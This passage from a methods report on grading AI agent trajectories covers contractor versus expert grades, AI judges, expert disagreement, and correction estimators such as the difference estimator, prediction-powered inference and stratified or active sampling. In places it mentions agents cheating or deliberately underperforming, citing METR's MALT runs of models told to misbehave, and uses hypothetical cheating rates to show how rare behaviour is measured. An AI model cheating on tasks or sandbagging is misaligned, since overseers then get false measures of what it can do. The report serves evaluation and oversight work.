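A stronger AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongly passed 13.1% of episodes and wrongly failed 13.2%. Its pass rate would have been almost exactly right, even though about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. Without the policy document, it missed six of the 11 forbidden changes to customer records in the sample. When Im gave it the document, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the human graders had approved on all three questions. Its J on task correctness fell from about 0.46 to 0.26.

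None of this evidence is about contractors, and even AI judges differ in whether they are too lenient or too strict. On 80 tasks, the AI judge used by Hu and colleagues never passed one that people had failed, but it failed five that people had passed. Using its grades would have given a pass rate of 18.8% instead of 25.0%, despite a kappa of 0.82.

### What is known about contractors

All these agreement figures come from students, researchers and other annotators, and none compares contractors with experts on the same trajectories. The figures help show which questions are hard, but an evaluator cannot use them to predict how accurate a particular group of contractors will be, especially if the tasks need knowledge that computer science students have and the contractors lack.

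Contractors helped review METR's MALT dataset, mainly by reading runs that appeared harmless to confirm that they contained no cheating, deliberate underperformance or similar behaviour. METR's estimate of 6% label error covers only the 8,229 runs that nobody had checked thoroughly, which METR labelled harmless because it had not detected or induced any bad behaviour in them. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how often contractors make mistakes.

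Treating MALT as typical grading work would also be risky. Of the 1,676 reviewed runs that contained a listed behaviour, 1,505 came from models that METR had instructed to misbehave, and METR describes many of these examples as obvious. Contractors who did well on them could still miss subtler cases, so an evaluator has to measure the error rate on a gold set rather than use one from MALT.

### When the cheap grade answers a different question

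A low-cost grade can be accurate about what it measures and still be a poor substitute for the expert standard. METR's *Research Update* on algorithmic and holistic evaluation compared software tests with manual review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), and its code passed the projects' tests in 38% of runs (95% interval ±19 percentage points). Reviewers examined 15 submissions, four of which had passed every test, and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

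The tests and the reviewers agreed on 11 of the 15 submissions, or 73%. Kappa is zero because the reviewers failed all 15. The four submissions that passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own for major components, and three of them had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four. The original tasks had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours, so the agent had done useful work even though it had not met the standard.

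The sample is tiny and the agent is old, but METR's 2026 study with four project maintainers also found a gap of about 24 points in the same direction. The gap can also be in the opposite direction. Im reports that *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which has expert labels for 1,302 web-agent trajectories, found that rule-based scoring gave agents too little credit.

Contractors could cause the same problem if they can tell whether a program runs but do not know the project's conventions. They would agree closely with one another and with the tests, but they would be using a different criterion from the experts. Before collecting thousands of grades, an evaluator can ask a few contractors to explain their verdicts and check whether they apply the experts' criterion.

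### The limit set by expert disagreement

Suppose two experts each reach the right verdict on 90% of trajectories, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A contractor who never made a mistake would match either expert on only 90%. More generally, if a contractor is right with probability $a$ and the expert with probability $e$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

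$$ae + (1-a)(1-e).$$

In the running example, contractors agreed with the experts on 87% of the gold set. If the expert verdicts were right 95% of the time, the contractors' accuracy would be higher, about 91% by the formula, because some of the 26 disagreements would be the experts' mistakes.

A grader's agreement with experts is easy to misjudge without knowing how often the experts agree with one another. In GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of professional work products, experts compared pairs of products made for the same task. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated AI grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The AI grader was therefore only five percentage points below a second expert, although 66% looks poor on its own.

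The most accurate AI judge tested by Wang and colleagues matched the final human labels on 90.9% of phone trajectories, while individual students agreed with each other on 88.4%. This doesn't mean the judge was more accurate than a student. The students settled the final labels after discussing their disagreements, so those labels contained fewer mistakes than any one student's verdicts. If we again assume independent mistakes, 88.4% pairwise agreement implies that each student was right about 94% of the time.

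Independence is a strong assumption, though. If two experts both miss the same hidden failure, they agree, and the calculation counts them both as right. Cheap graders may also fail on the trajectories that careful graders disagree on. Sun and colleagues built a hard subset mostly from trajectories their annotators had disagreed on, and the best of 27 AI judges scored below 70% on it. Contractors may well struggle on such cases too, in which case the formula would not give their true accuracy.

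Mistakes in the standard also affect the final capability figure. If experts wrongly flag 5% of honest trajectories and miss 5% of cheating ones, an agent that cheats in 2% of trajectories will appear to cheat in about 7%. The evaluator therefore needs more accurate expert verdicts for rare behaviours, which usually means reading each trajectory more than once.

### How double grading and adjudication help

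When two experts are each right 90% of the time, the evaluator can send their disagreements to a third, equally accurate expert. If all their mistakes are independent, the final verdict is right about 97% of the time. The third expert reads only 18% of the trajectories, or 36 out of a gold set of 200. The remaining errors are the 1% of trajectories on which the first two experts were both wrong and the 1.8% on which the third expert chose wrongly.

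Hu and colleagues used a third annotator in this way. Sun and colleagues had two senior reviewers examine each disputed trajectory together, and the students recruited by Wang and colleagues discussed their own disagreements. Discussion can bring out evidence that one person missed, but it can also let the more confident person win. Writing down each original verdict and the reason for any change makes it possible to check afterwards which happened.

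None of these procedures catches a mistake that both experts made, because only disagreements reach the adjudicator. Sun and colleagues later re-examined 373 trajectories while building their hard subset and found 18 with wrong labels. An evaluator can look for such errors by mixing a random sample of trajectories the experts agreed on with the disputed ones, without telling the adjudicator which are which.

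The adjudicator should not see the contractors' verdicts either. If the evaluator re-examines only the trajectories on which an expert and a contractor disagree, every changed verdict moves the expert towards the contractor, and cases where both were wrong are never reviewed. Measured agreement can then only rise, even if the contractors are no better than they first appeared.

Benchmark builders also tend to discard difficult cases. Sun and colleagues dropped 109 of 1,128 trajectories for quality problems that remained after annotation, and Zhang and colleagues excluded 60 of 1,200 because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support. This is reasonable for a clean test of AI judges, but it would leave a certification gold set with only the clear trajectories, while the contractors' 2,000 grades would still include unclear ones. If experts cannot settle 10 of 200 trajectories,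 the evaluator should keep them and calculate the pass rate twice, counting all ten as passes and then as failures, which will give results five percentage points apart.

### Writing down the rules, and where rules run out

Many disagreements are about what should count as a pass, and a written rubric can settle those before grading starts. Sun and colleagues told annotators to fail an agent that gave a correct answer without finding or checking it in the software. Im's graders decided that an agent still had to make a change if the customer had confirmed it before ending the conversation, and they applied this rule to seven episodes.

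Im added that rule only during adjudication. This was fair to the two graders, who settled the final labels together. But if contractors had already graded the same episodes under the earlier rubric, some of their verdicts would have counted as errors because the rubric had changed. An evaluator can avoid this by having experts grade a small practice set first, revising the rubric, and giving the final version to the experts and the contractors before either group grades the certification trajectories.

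Graders also need the same evidence. In Im's study, an audit before labelling found that the files prepared for the two graders cut off some tool results, and Im regenerated all the files. Contractors who receive shortened transcripts may disagree with experts about facts they could not see.

A rubric cannot determine the right grade when experts want different things from an agent. Two experts may agree that an agent broke a rule, noticed the mistake and reversed it. One may pass the attempt because they care about the customer's final position, while the other may fail it because they think an agent that breaks rules at all is unsafe. Rereading the trajectory will not settle this disagreement. Im's graders took the first view of compliance when they chose to judge only the final state.

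The same is true of whether code is good enough to merge. METR notes that the two projects it studied had very high standards for documentation and testing, and that many other projects have lower ones. An expert from a small project might therefore pass code that these reviewers failed, even if both understood it correctly.

Adjudication still produces a verdict in such cases, but the verdict depends on whose values the adjudicator adopts. Contractors have no single true pass rate to match until the evaluator chooses a standard. If the choice matters to the people who will use the result, the evaluator can have experts grade the gold set under both standards and report a pass rate for each. The contractors may be good enough under one standard but not the other.

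## How does a small expert sample correct the contractors' totals?

Survey statisticians call the design in the running example two-phase sampling, in which every item gets a cheap measurement and a random subset also gets an expensive one. Jerzy Neyman described it in 1938. In his version, a survey team sorts a large sample of people into groups by a trait that is cheap to record, takes the expensive measurement for a few people chosen at random from each group, and weights each group's average by the group's size. In 1970 Aaron Tenenbein worked out the case in which both measurements are yes or no and the cheap one is sometimes wrong, as with contractor and expert grades.

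Tenenbein's method needs only the gold-set table and the contractors' totals. Experts passed 72 of the 90 gold trajectories that contractors had passed, or 80%, and 8 of the 110 that contractors had failed, or 7.3%. Across all 2,000 trajectories, contractors passed 920 and failed 1,080. If the same rates hold, experts would pass about 736 of the 920 and 79 of the 1,080. The total is about 815, or 40.7%, compared with the contractors' 46%.

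### The difference estimator

A simpler correction takes the contractors' pass rate on all $N$ trajectories and adds the average gap between expert and contractor on the $n$ gold trajectories. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the expert standard passes trajectory $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $C_i$ be the same for the contractors. Then

$$\hat\theta_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{gold}} (Y_i - C_i) = 0.46 + (0.40 - 0.45) = 0.41.$$

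This is the difference estimator. The reason it works is an identity that holds for any two lists of numbers:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (Y_i - C_i).$$

The left side is the pass rate the evaluator wants. The evaluator already knows the first term on the right, because contractors graded all 2,000 trajectories. The second term is the average of 2,000 gaps, each of which is −1, 0 or 1, and the gold set contains 200 of them. If the evaluator chose those 200 at random, their average may be too high or too low, but its mean over all possible random samples equals the average of the full 2,000, so the estimate is unbiased.

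That argument doesn't depend on how good the contractors are. Suppose a spreadsheet error had swapped all their passes and fails. They would appear to pass 54% of all trajectories and 55% of the gold set, and the difference estimate would be 0.54 + (0.40 − 0.55) = 39%. That differs from 41% only because of which trajectories were sampled.

The contractors don't have to be consistent either. A contractor might grade the same transcript differently on another day, but the argument depends only on the recorded grade, which is a fixed number.

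Bad grades do cost precision. The standard error of the difference estimate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{s_e^2}{n}},$$

where $s_e^2$ is the variance of the gaps. In the example it is $0.13 - 0.05^2 = 0.1275$. The factor $1 - n/N$, called the finite-population correction, is there because experts have already graded a tenth of the trajectories and only the rest are uncertain. The standard error is 2.4 points, so the 95% margin (1.96 standard errors) is about 4.7 points. For the expert grades alone, the relevant variance is that of the expert verdicts themselves, 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, and the margin is about 6.4 points.

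### Giving the contractors' grades a weight

The difference estimate can also be written as the experts' 40% plus an adjustment for the luck of the draw. Contractors passed 46% of all trajectories but only 45% of the gold set, so the gold set probably contains slightly too few good trajectories. The only question is how far to move the experts' figure in response:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_{\text{gold}} + \lambda\,(\bar C_{\text{all}} - \bar C_{\text{gold}}).$$

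A weight $\lambda$ of 0 ignores the contractors, and a weight of 1 gives the difference estimate. The weight that minimises the variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, C)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)} = \frac{0.36 - 0.40 \times 0.45}{0.45 \times 0.55} = \frac{0.18}{0.2475} \approx 0.73.$$

This is the slope from a regression of expert verdicts on contractor verdicts, so the result is called the regression estimator. Here it gives 0.40 + 0.73 × 0.01, or 40.7%.

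This exactly matches Tenenbein's answer. With pass or fail grades, the slope is the experts' pass rate among trajectories that contractors passed minus their pass rate among those that contractors failed, 80% − 7.3%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for such grades the optimally weighted estimator has the smallest variance of any well-behaved estimator in large samples, so an evaluator who has only the contractors' and experts' verdicts has no reason to look for a better formula.

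The margin comes from replacing $s_e^2$ with $\mathrm{Var}(Y)(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the expert and contractor verdicts. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.74 and $\rho^2$ about 0.55, which gives a margin of 4.3 points. Without the contractors' verdicts, experts would have had to grade about 390 trajectories to get the same margin.

The weight matters more when the contractors are worse or the agent is weaker:

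| | Experts alone | Difference estimator | Regression estimator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running example | 6.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Contractors toss coins | 6.4 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| Passes and fails swapped | 6.4 | 12.1 | 4.3 |
| Same contractors, agent with a 5% pass rate | 2.9 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

(95% margins in percentage points, for 2,000 trajectories of which experts grade 200.)

In the last three rows, the difference estimator is worse than using the expert grades alone. According to Song and colleagues, when the gold fraction is small, the unweighted correction helps only if $\mathrm{Var}(C) < 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,C)$, which is the same as an optimal weight above one half. The optimal weight is 0 for the coin-tossers and 0.23 for the weaker agent. The weaker agent's weight is low even though its contractors have the same sensitivity and specificity as in the first row, because most of the trajectories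 they pass are failures.

The swapped grades get a weight of −0.73, which undoes the swap. Some versions of the method restrict the weight to between 0 and 1 and would set it to 0 here, which is harmless. But an evaluator who sees a negative weight should look for a data error before publishing.

### The same estimators under newer names

Machine-learning researchers know these formulas as prediction-powered inference (PPI). Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors published PPI in 2023 for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. Its estimate of an average is the mean prediction plus a "rectifier", the mean error (label minus prediction) on the labelled items. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) added the weight $\lambda$, chosen from the data, and called this step power tuning.

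Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that, for an average, PPI is algebraically identical to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, and that PPI++ is the generalized regression estimator (GREG) from survey sampling. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026), also a survey-sampling paper, makes the same identification. In *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) use the old name, "difference estimate", and observe that few people in AI had heard of it until recently.

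Angelopoulos and colleagues mention survey sampling in the PPI++ paper, but describe its techniques as limited to simple quantities. The description is fair in that PPI added support for quantities such as regression coefficients, which can measure how an agent's success depends on task length. But a pass rate is a simple quantity, so an evaluator can estimate it with a formula available by 1976 and draw on fifty years of work on stratification, sample allocation and diagnostics.

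PPI++ usually keeps the gold set separate from the remaining items, so its formula for the weight includes an extra factor of $1/(1 + n/N)$, where $N$ counts only the remaining items. In the example, contractors passed 830 of the other 1,800 trajectories, or 46.1%, and the extra factor lowers the weight from 0.73 to 0.65. The estimate is still 40.7%.

### These 2,000 trajectories, or future runs?

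The margins so far treat the 2,000 trajectories as the whole population, so they cover only the uncertainty about how many of these attempts the experts would pass. A capability claim is usually about how often the agent would succeed if it attempted such tasks again. For that claim, the 2,000 attempts are themselves a sample, and running the agent again would give somewhat different results.

If the attempts are independent, the variance grows by $p(1-p)/N$, here $0.24/2{,}000$, and the point estimates stay the same. The margin rises from 4.3 to 4.8 points for the regression estimator, from 4.7 to 5.2 for the difference estimator, and from 6.4 to 6.8 for the experts alone. The interval of 33% to 47% given earlier for the experts' 40% already includes this added variance. Mozer points out that an interval for one of these targets does not necessarily have the right coverage for the other.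 For a claim about what an agent can do, the wider interval is the safer default.

Trajectories are often not independent, though. Suppose the 2,000 trajectories were ten attempts at each of 200 tasks, and the agent either always solved a task or never did. The evaluator would then have seen only 200 independent outcomes. For a claim about new tasks of the same type, the added variance would be $0.24/200$, and the regression estimator's margin would be 8.1 points. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and full independence. This part of the uncertainty shrinks only with more tasks, not with more expert or contractor grading. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that PPI research has mostly assumed independent data, and lists handling clustered data like this as an important next step.

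### Why a known selection probability protects the estimate

Statisticians who study missing data have a more general form of the same estimator:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{gold}} \frac{Y_i - m_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Here $m_i$ is any guess at the expert's verdict on trajectory $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the trajectory was selected for the gold set. If the guess is the contractor grade and every trajectory had a 10% chance of selection, the formula reduces to the difference estimator.

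The formula is "doubly robust", which means that it works if either the guesses or the selection probabilities are correct. If the guesses are correct on average for each type of trajectory, their errors cancel out in the second sum, and the evaluator's weights matter little. If the selection probabilities are correct, the weighted gold set represents all 2,000 trajectories, so the second sum removes whatever error the guesses contain.

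An evaluator who picks the gold set with a random number generator sets the selection probabilities and therefore knows them. This satisfies one of the two conditions by design, so the evaluator doesn't have to show that the guesses are good. If experts choose what to read, the evaluator loses this guarantee.

Suppose half of the 2,000 transcripts are long, and the contractors' pass rate is 9 points too high on long transcripts and 1 point too high on short ones, making it 5 points too high overall. To save time, the experts grade 200 transcripts, all of them short. The difference estimator then subtracts 1 point from the contractors' 46% and gives 45%, whereas a random gold set would give 41% on average. Grading more short transcripts would not help. Nor would better modelling of the selection probabilities, because the long transcripts had no chance of being selected. Correcting the estimate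 would require knowing the contractors' error on long transcripts, which the gold set was meant to measure.

Song and colleagues point out that basic PPI is not doubly robust in this sense, because it assumes every item had the same probability of selection, whether or not that is true. Unequal probabilities are fine if the evaluator knows them and divides by them, as the formula does. In practice, the more common threat is an unfinished gold set. If the evaluator draws 200 trajectories at random and the experts skip the 20 longest, the remaining 180 are no longer a random sample.

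The correction is also valid only for the sampled group as a whole. If the 2,000 trajectories came equally from two agents, and contractors were 9 points too generous to the first and 1 point too generous to the second, subtracting 5 points from both would give the right overall total. But the first agent's rate would still be 4 points too high and the second's would be 4 points too low, so the comparison between them would be off by 8 points. Mozer derives this bias for experiments with a treated and an untreated group and shows that a larger gold set doesn't reduce it. The evaluator can avoid it by correcting each agent's rate with gold trajectories from that agent.

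### What the correction has gained in practice

The published applications use AI graders or other machine predictions, so they show how the estimators behave on real data but not how much contractors' grades would contribute.

Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 human-annotated queries, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 other queries reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-annotated queries alone would have given. The judgments cost $946. Using Claude 3 Haiku instead cost $79 and reduced the standard error to 3.86.

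Most of the 60,000 AI-judged queries were unnecessary. Divekar found that 3,000, or 100 for each human-annotated query, gave nearly the same standard error. The running example has only ten contractor-graded trajectories for each expert-graded one, but adding more would help little there too. If contractors graded 20,000 trajectories instead of 2,000, the regression estimator's margin for future runs would shrink from 4.8 points to 4.6.

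Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a production search system, with 100 human labels and 8,400 AI judgments. A live test on customers confirmed the ranking. The AI judgments alone could not distinguish the versions, because the judge scored all of them too high. One correct ranking of three systems is weak evidence, since a random guess would be right one time in six.

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) estimated the accuracy of image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence as the grade to be corrected. On average over 250 random splits of the data, the correction improved the estimates about as much as adding 50% more human labels would have.

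The correction sometimes gives no gain over using the expert sample alone. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, on three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons, and treated a random tenth of the human votes as the gold set. The judges were weak, with a Youden's J between 0.14 and 0.46. Without correction, their 90% intervals missed the true win rate every time in some cases. The weighted correction fixed the judges' bias and brought coverage close to 90%, with intervals 27 to 30 points wide. Chen and colleagues don't compare this with using the human votes alone, but the standard formula gives widths of roughly 23 to 26 points for 41 to 49 votes, so it seems the evaluator would have done just as well without the judges.

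### When the cheap grades are not worth using

The gain from the correction depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between contractor and expert grades. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* gives a rule of thumb that the correction reduces the number of expert grades needed by a fraction of about $\rho^2$. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, concludes from simulations of AI judges that the correction is worthwhile when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and that below 0.2 the judge is too poor to use. In the running example, the contractors' $\rho^2$ is 0.55, but it drops to 0.18 when they grade the weaker agent, even though their sensitivity and specificity are the same.

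These cut-offs are judgments about what is worth the effort, and contractors cost more than AI judges. An evaluator who already has contractor grades should use them if their correlation with the expert grades is positive and the gold set can measure it well. Before paying for contractor grades, an evaluator should work out how many expert grades the same money would buy.

A weighted correction can make the estimate less precise when the gold set is small, because the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same few expert grades, and errors in the weight add noise. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that power tuning, which estimates this weight, is "essentially never worse" than using the labelled data alone, but their proof applies as the gold set grows without limit. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the exact variance for small gold sets, assuming unlimited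 contractor grades. For normally distributed data, they found that the correction helps only if the correlation between contractor and expert grades exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of gold items. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 gold items and 0.07 for 200.

If the contractors' grades are pure noise, one weighted version of the method inflates the variance by a factor of $1 + 2/(n-2)$, where $n$ is the number of expert-graded items. That is an 11% increase with 20 items and 1% with 200. So Mani and colleagues are right that the guarantee fails in small samples, but the increase is too small to matter for an evaluator with a few hundred expert grades. The unweighted estimator's increase doesn't go away with more expert grades, which is a good reason to prefer the weighted one.

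### Do the intervals hold in small gold sets?

All the margins above rely on the normal approximation, the assumption that estimates from repeated samples would follow a bell curve. Several recent studies have tested how reliable this assumption is.

Chen and colleagues simulated a setting very close to the running example, with 2,000 items and about 20, 100 or 200 expert labels. The simulated grader had a sensitivity and specificity between 60% and 80%, and the true pass rate ranged from 10% to 90%. The corrected 90% intervals contained the true pass rate close to 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues computed the intervals on the log-odds scale, which keeps them between 0% and 100% and improves coverage near those ends. Because they simulated only the grader's error rates and nothing specific to AI, the result should hold for contractors with similar error rates.

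Mani and colleagues found worse results on a dataset of protein structures. With 20 gold items and a correlation of 0.81, the tuned intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the gold labels alone. They attribute this to the usual variance formula, which always makes the tuned interval narrower, even when the apparent correlation is due to chance. Their remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the gold set in half, uses each half to choose the weight for the other, and averages the two estimates.

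Fitting a single weight on 200 gold trajectories has little effect on the confidence interval's coverage, but fitting a more complex correction can lower it. An evaluator might train a model on the gold set to predict the expert verdict from the contractor grade, the transcript's length and the type of task. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated this with 2,000 items and 200 labels. When the researchers trained a flexible model on those labels and reused them for the correction, nominal 95% intervals covered the truth only 87.1% of the time. Cross-fitting restored coverage to 94.0%.

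*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* reports that its formulas differ noticeably from simulated results when there are fewer than 20 labelled items, and Arawjo's software does not report corrected statistics for fewer than 15. Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed data, for samples under 100, because they were too narrow in nearly all of the simulations.

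When the behaviour is rare, a large number of gold items does not guarantee a reliable margin of error. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which studies methods that choose items for labelling as they go, reports confidence intervals that missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events. The basic estimators have the same weakness. Suppose an agent cheated in 50 of 2,000 trajectories, and contractors caught 40 of those cases and raised no false alarms. The true rate is 2.5% and the contractors' rate is 2.0%. A random gold set of 200 has about a 35% chance of containing none of the ten missed cases. When that happens, experts and contractors agree on every gold trajectory, so the variance of the gaps between their grades is zero, and both estimators give a cheating rate of 2.0% with a margin of error of zero.

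The gold set doesn't support that much confidence. If experts find no missed cases in 200 random trajectories, the exact binomial method gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of trajectories with a missed case. The evaluator should report that the cheating rate could be as high as 3.5%.

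## Which trajectories should the experts grade?

Experts should grade a random sample of trajectories. The sampling can favour trajectories that contractors passed, hard tasks or doubtful cases, as long as the evaluator knows every trajectory's chance of selection and none is zero.

Convenience samples usually fail both conditions. In the earlier example, a gold set of short transcripts made contractors look better than they were. A gold set of cases that contractors disagreed on would make them look worse. The evaluator may be able to guess the direction of this error but can't work out its size.

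Experts can grade every disputed trajectory and still produce sound totals if they also grade a random sample of the rest. If contractors disputed 100 of the 2,000 trajectories, experts can grade all 100 plus a random 100 of the other 1,900. Each disputed trajectory then counts once in the totals, and each sampled one counts 19 times.

### Checking only the passes

A common shortcut is to have experts check only the trajectories that contractors passed, because a false success is more embarrassing than a false failure. In the running example, contractors passed 46% of all trajectories, and experts would confirm about 80% of those passes. The estimate would then be 0.46 × 0.80 = 36.8%, compared with 40.7% from the random gold set.

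The missing 3.9 points come from runs that contractors wrongly failed, about 79 of the 1,080 failures. Experts never see these runs, so grading more of the contractors' passes only makes the 36.8% estimate more precise. From these data alone, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 36.8% to 90.8%, if every contractor failure were a mistake. After allowing for sampling error, an evaluator can use the 36.8% to support a claim that an agent succeeds at least that often, but not a claim that a dangerous capability is rare.

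Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors often order a definitive examination for patients who test positive but not for most of the others, which distorts the test's apparent accuracy. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) credits Begg and Greenes (1983) with showing that the analysis has to account for this selection.

A milder form arises when experts check some failures but a larger share of the passes. Suppose they grade 145 passes and 55 failures, and confirm them at the same rates as before:

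| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Chance of selection | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors pass | 116 | 29 | 145/920 = 15.8% | 6.3 |
| Contractors fail | 4 | 51 | 55/1,080 = 5.1% | 19.6 |

Without weights, the table gives a pass rate of 60%, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 64%. All three are wrong because the sample over-represents passes. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each graded trajectory as one divided by its chance of selection, so that it represents similar trajectories in the full set. The expert passes then add up to 116 × 6.34 + 4 × 19.64, or about 815 of 2,000, which is 40.7% again. Weighted sensitivity is 90% and weighted specificity is 84%. Kappa and the other agreement statistics need the same weights. If experts check no failures, each failure's chance of selection is zero and its weight is undefined.

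### Stratified sampling and Neyman's rule

The 145 and 55 were arbitrary. Stratified sampling, which takes a separate random sample from each group (stratum) as in Neyman's 1938 design, has a rule for choosing such numbers. If group $h$ holds a share $W_h$ of the trajectories, and expert verdicts within it have standard deviation $S_h$, Neyman's rule for dividing $n$ expert grades is

$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_j W_j S_j}.$$

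Experts grade more trajectories from larger groups and from groups where their verdicts vary more. If they would pass every trajectory in a group, one grade would be as informative as a hundred.

If we stratify by contractor grade, passes have $W = 0.46$ and $S = \sqrt{0.80 \times 0.20} = 0.40$. Failures have $W = 0.54$ and $S \approx 0.26$, since experts overturn 7.3% of them. The products $WS$ are 0.184 and 0.140, so about 114 of the 200 expert grades go to passes and 86 to failures.

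Stratifying the gold set by contractor grade reduces the 95% margin only slightly, from 4.34 points for a simple random gold set with the regression correction to 4.25. Adding eight randomly chosen expert grades would have reduced it by as much. Stratifying adds little because the correction already uses the contractor grade to separate likely passes from likely failures. The random gold set's split of 90 and 110 was also close to the best one.

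Two other hypothetical examples show when unequal allocation helps. In the first, contractors flag 100 of 2,000 trajectories as cheating. Experts would confirm 40 of the flags and find four more cheating trajectories among the other 1,900. In the second, contractors can only guess on 400 trajectories that need specialist knowledge, but they grade 98% of the rest correctly.

| | Random gold set, corrected | Neyman's rule | Random grades needed to match |
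| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running example | 4.34 | 4.25 | 208 |
| Rare cheating | 1.56 | 0.79 | about 600 |
| Contractors guess on a fifth | 3.32 | 2.69 | about 290 |

(The middle columns are 95% margins in percentage points with 200 expert grades. In the last row, both designs also use the specialist and ordinary groups in the correction.)

In the cheating example, 72 of the 200 grades go to the 100 flagged trajectories, compared with about ten in a random gold set. The margin of 0.79 is the estimate's typical error, but an evaluator may not be able to demonstrate it from the sample, because the other 128 grades will probably include none of the four missed cases. Finding no missed cases in 128 grades rules out a miss rate above about 2.3% among unflagged trajectories, while finding none in the roughly 190 that a random gold set would include rules out anything above 1.6%. An evaluator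 who needs to show that cheating is rare should therefore give the unflagged trajectories more grades than Neyman allocation does.

In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) saw a similar pattern with simulated automatic graders. Stratifying didn't help when the grader behaved the same way in both strata, but it helped a lot when the grader's bias or noise differed between them. On a real dataset of summaries, they stratified by an AI grader's scores and used its confidence to allocate the human ratings among the strata. With 300 human ratings, the confidence interval was about as narrow as 600 human ratings alone would have given.

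But Neyman's rule needs an estimate of how much expert verdicts vary within each group before the experts have graded anything. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested using an AI judge's confidence to make that estimate. They used 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 human-labelled answers each, revealed 250 labels per system, and compared the rule's quotas with proportional ones. The rule's quotas reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for one of the others. In that system's top group, the judge was almost certain that every answer was good, so the rule cut the group's quota from 25 labels to five, although humans had accepted only 77% of those answers.

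Liu and colleagues recommend proportional sampling within strata for evaluators without relevant earlier labels, which is sensible for contractor grades too. In the running example, this means sampling 92 passes and 108 failures. It requires no extra labels and prevents the sample from having too many passes or failures by chance. An evaluator with an older gold set from similar tasks and the same contractors has better grounds for departing from proportional quotas. Using too many strata can leave too few labels in each for a stable standard error. With 100 labels and 40 strata, Liu and colleagues found that 30 strata received only two labels each.

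### Choosing individual trajectories

Active selection applies the same idea to single trajectories. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed collecting labels mainly where a machine-learning model is uncertain and relying on its predictions elsewhere. With contractor grades, the procedure would be as follows:

1. For every trajectory, the evaluator estimates the chance that the contractor's verdict is wrong. Earlier gold sets, contractors' own confidence ratings, transcript length and the type of task can all help.
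2. The evaluator makes the selection probability proportional to the square root of that chance, scaled so that the probabilities add up to the number of expert grades in the budget. A trajectory with a 25% chance of error is then five times as likely to be selected as one with a 1% chance.
3. The evaluator blends these probabilities with a uniform rate, so that none gets close to zero. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses a weighted average of the two. With equal weights and a budget of 200 out of 2,000, every trajectory has at least a 5% chance.
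4. A random number generator decides on each trajectory separately, and the evaluator records the probability used.
5. The evaluator corrects the contractors' pass rate as before, dividing each gap between expert and contractor by its selection probability.

The blending in the third step matters because a bad guess about where contractors go wrong can cause a large error in the estimate. Suppose a trajectory looked safe and had a 1% chance of selection, but it was selected and the expert disagreed with the contractor. That disagreement would count 100 times and move the estimate by five percentage points. With a minimum probability of 5%, it could move the estimate by at most one point. The estimator is unbiased either way, but without the minimum its result depends heavily on a few draws.

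Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, demonstrated the problem on a survey about a US presidential candidate. When they trained the model on little data, its uncertainty scores were poor and active selection did worse than uniform sampling. They then blended the two methods, choosing the mix from an estimate of the model's errors and allowing for mistakes in that estimate, and the blend did better than either. On three text-labelling tasks that used GPT-4o's stated confidence, the blend was essentially never worse than either method.

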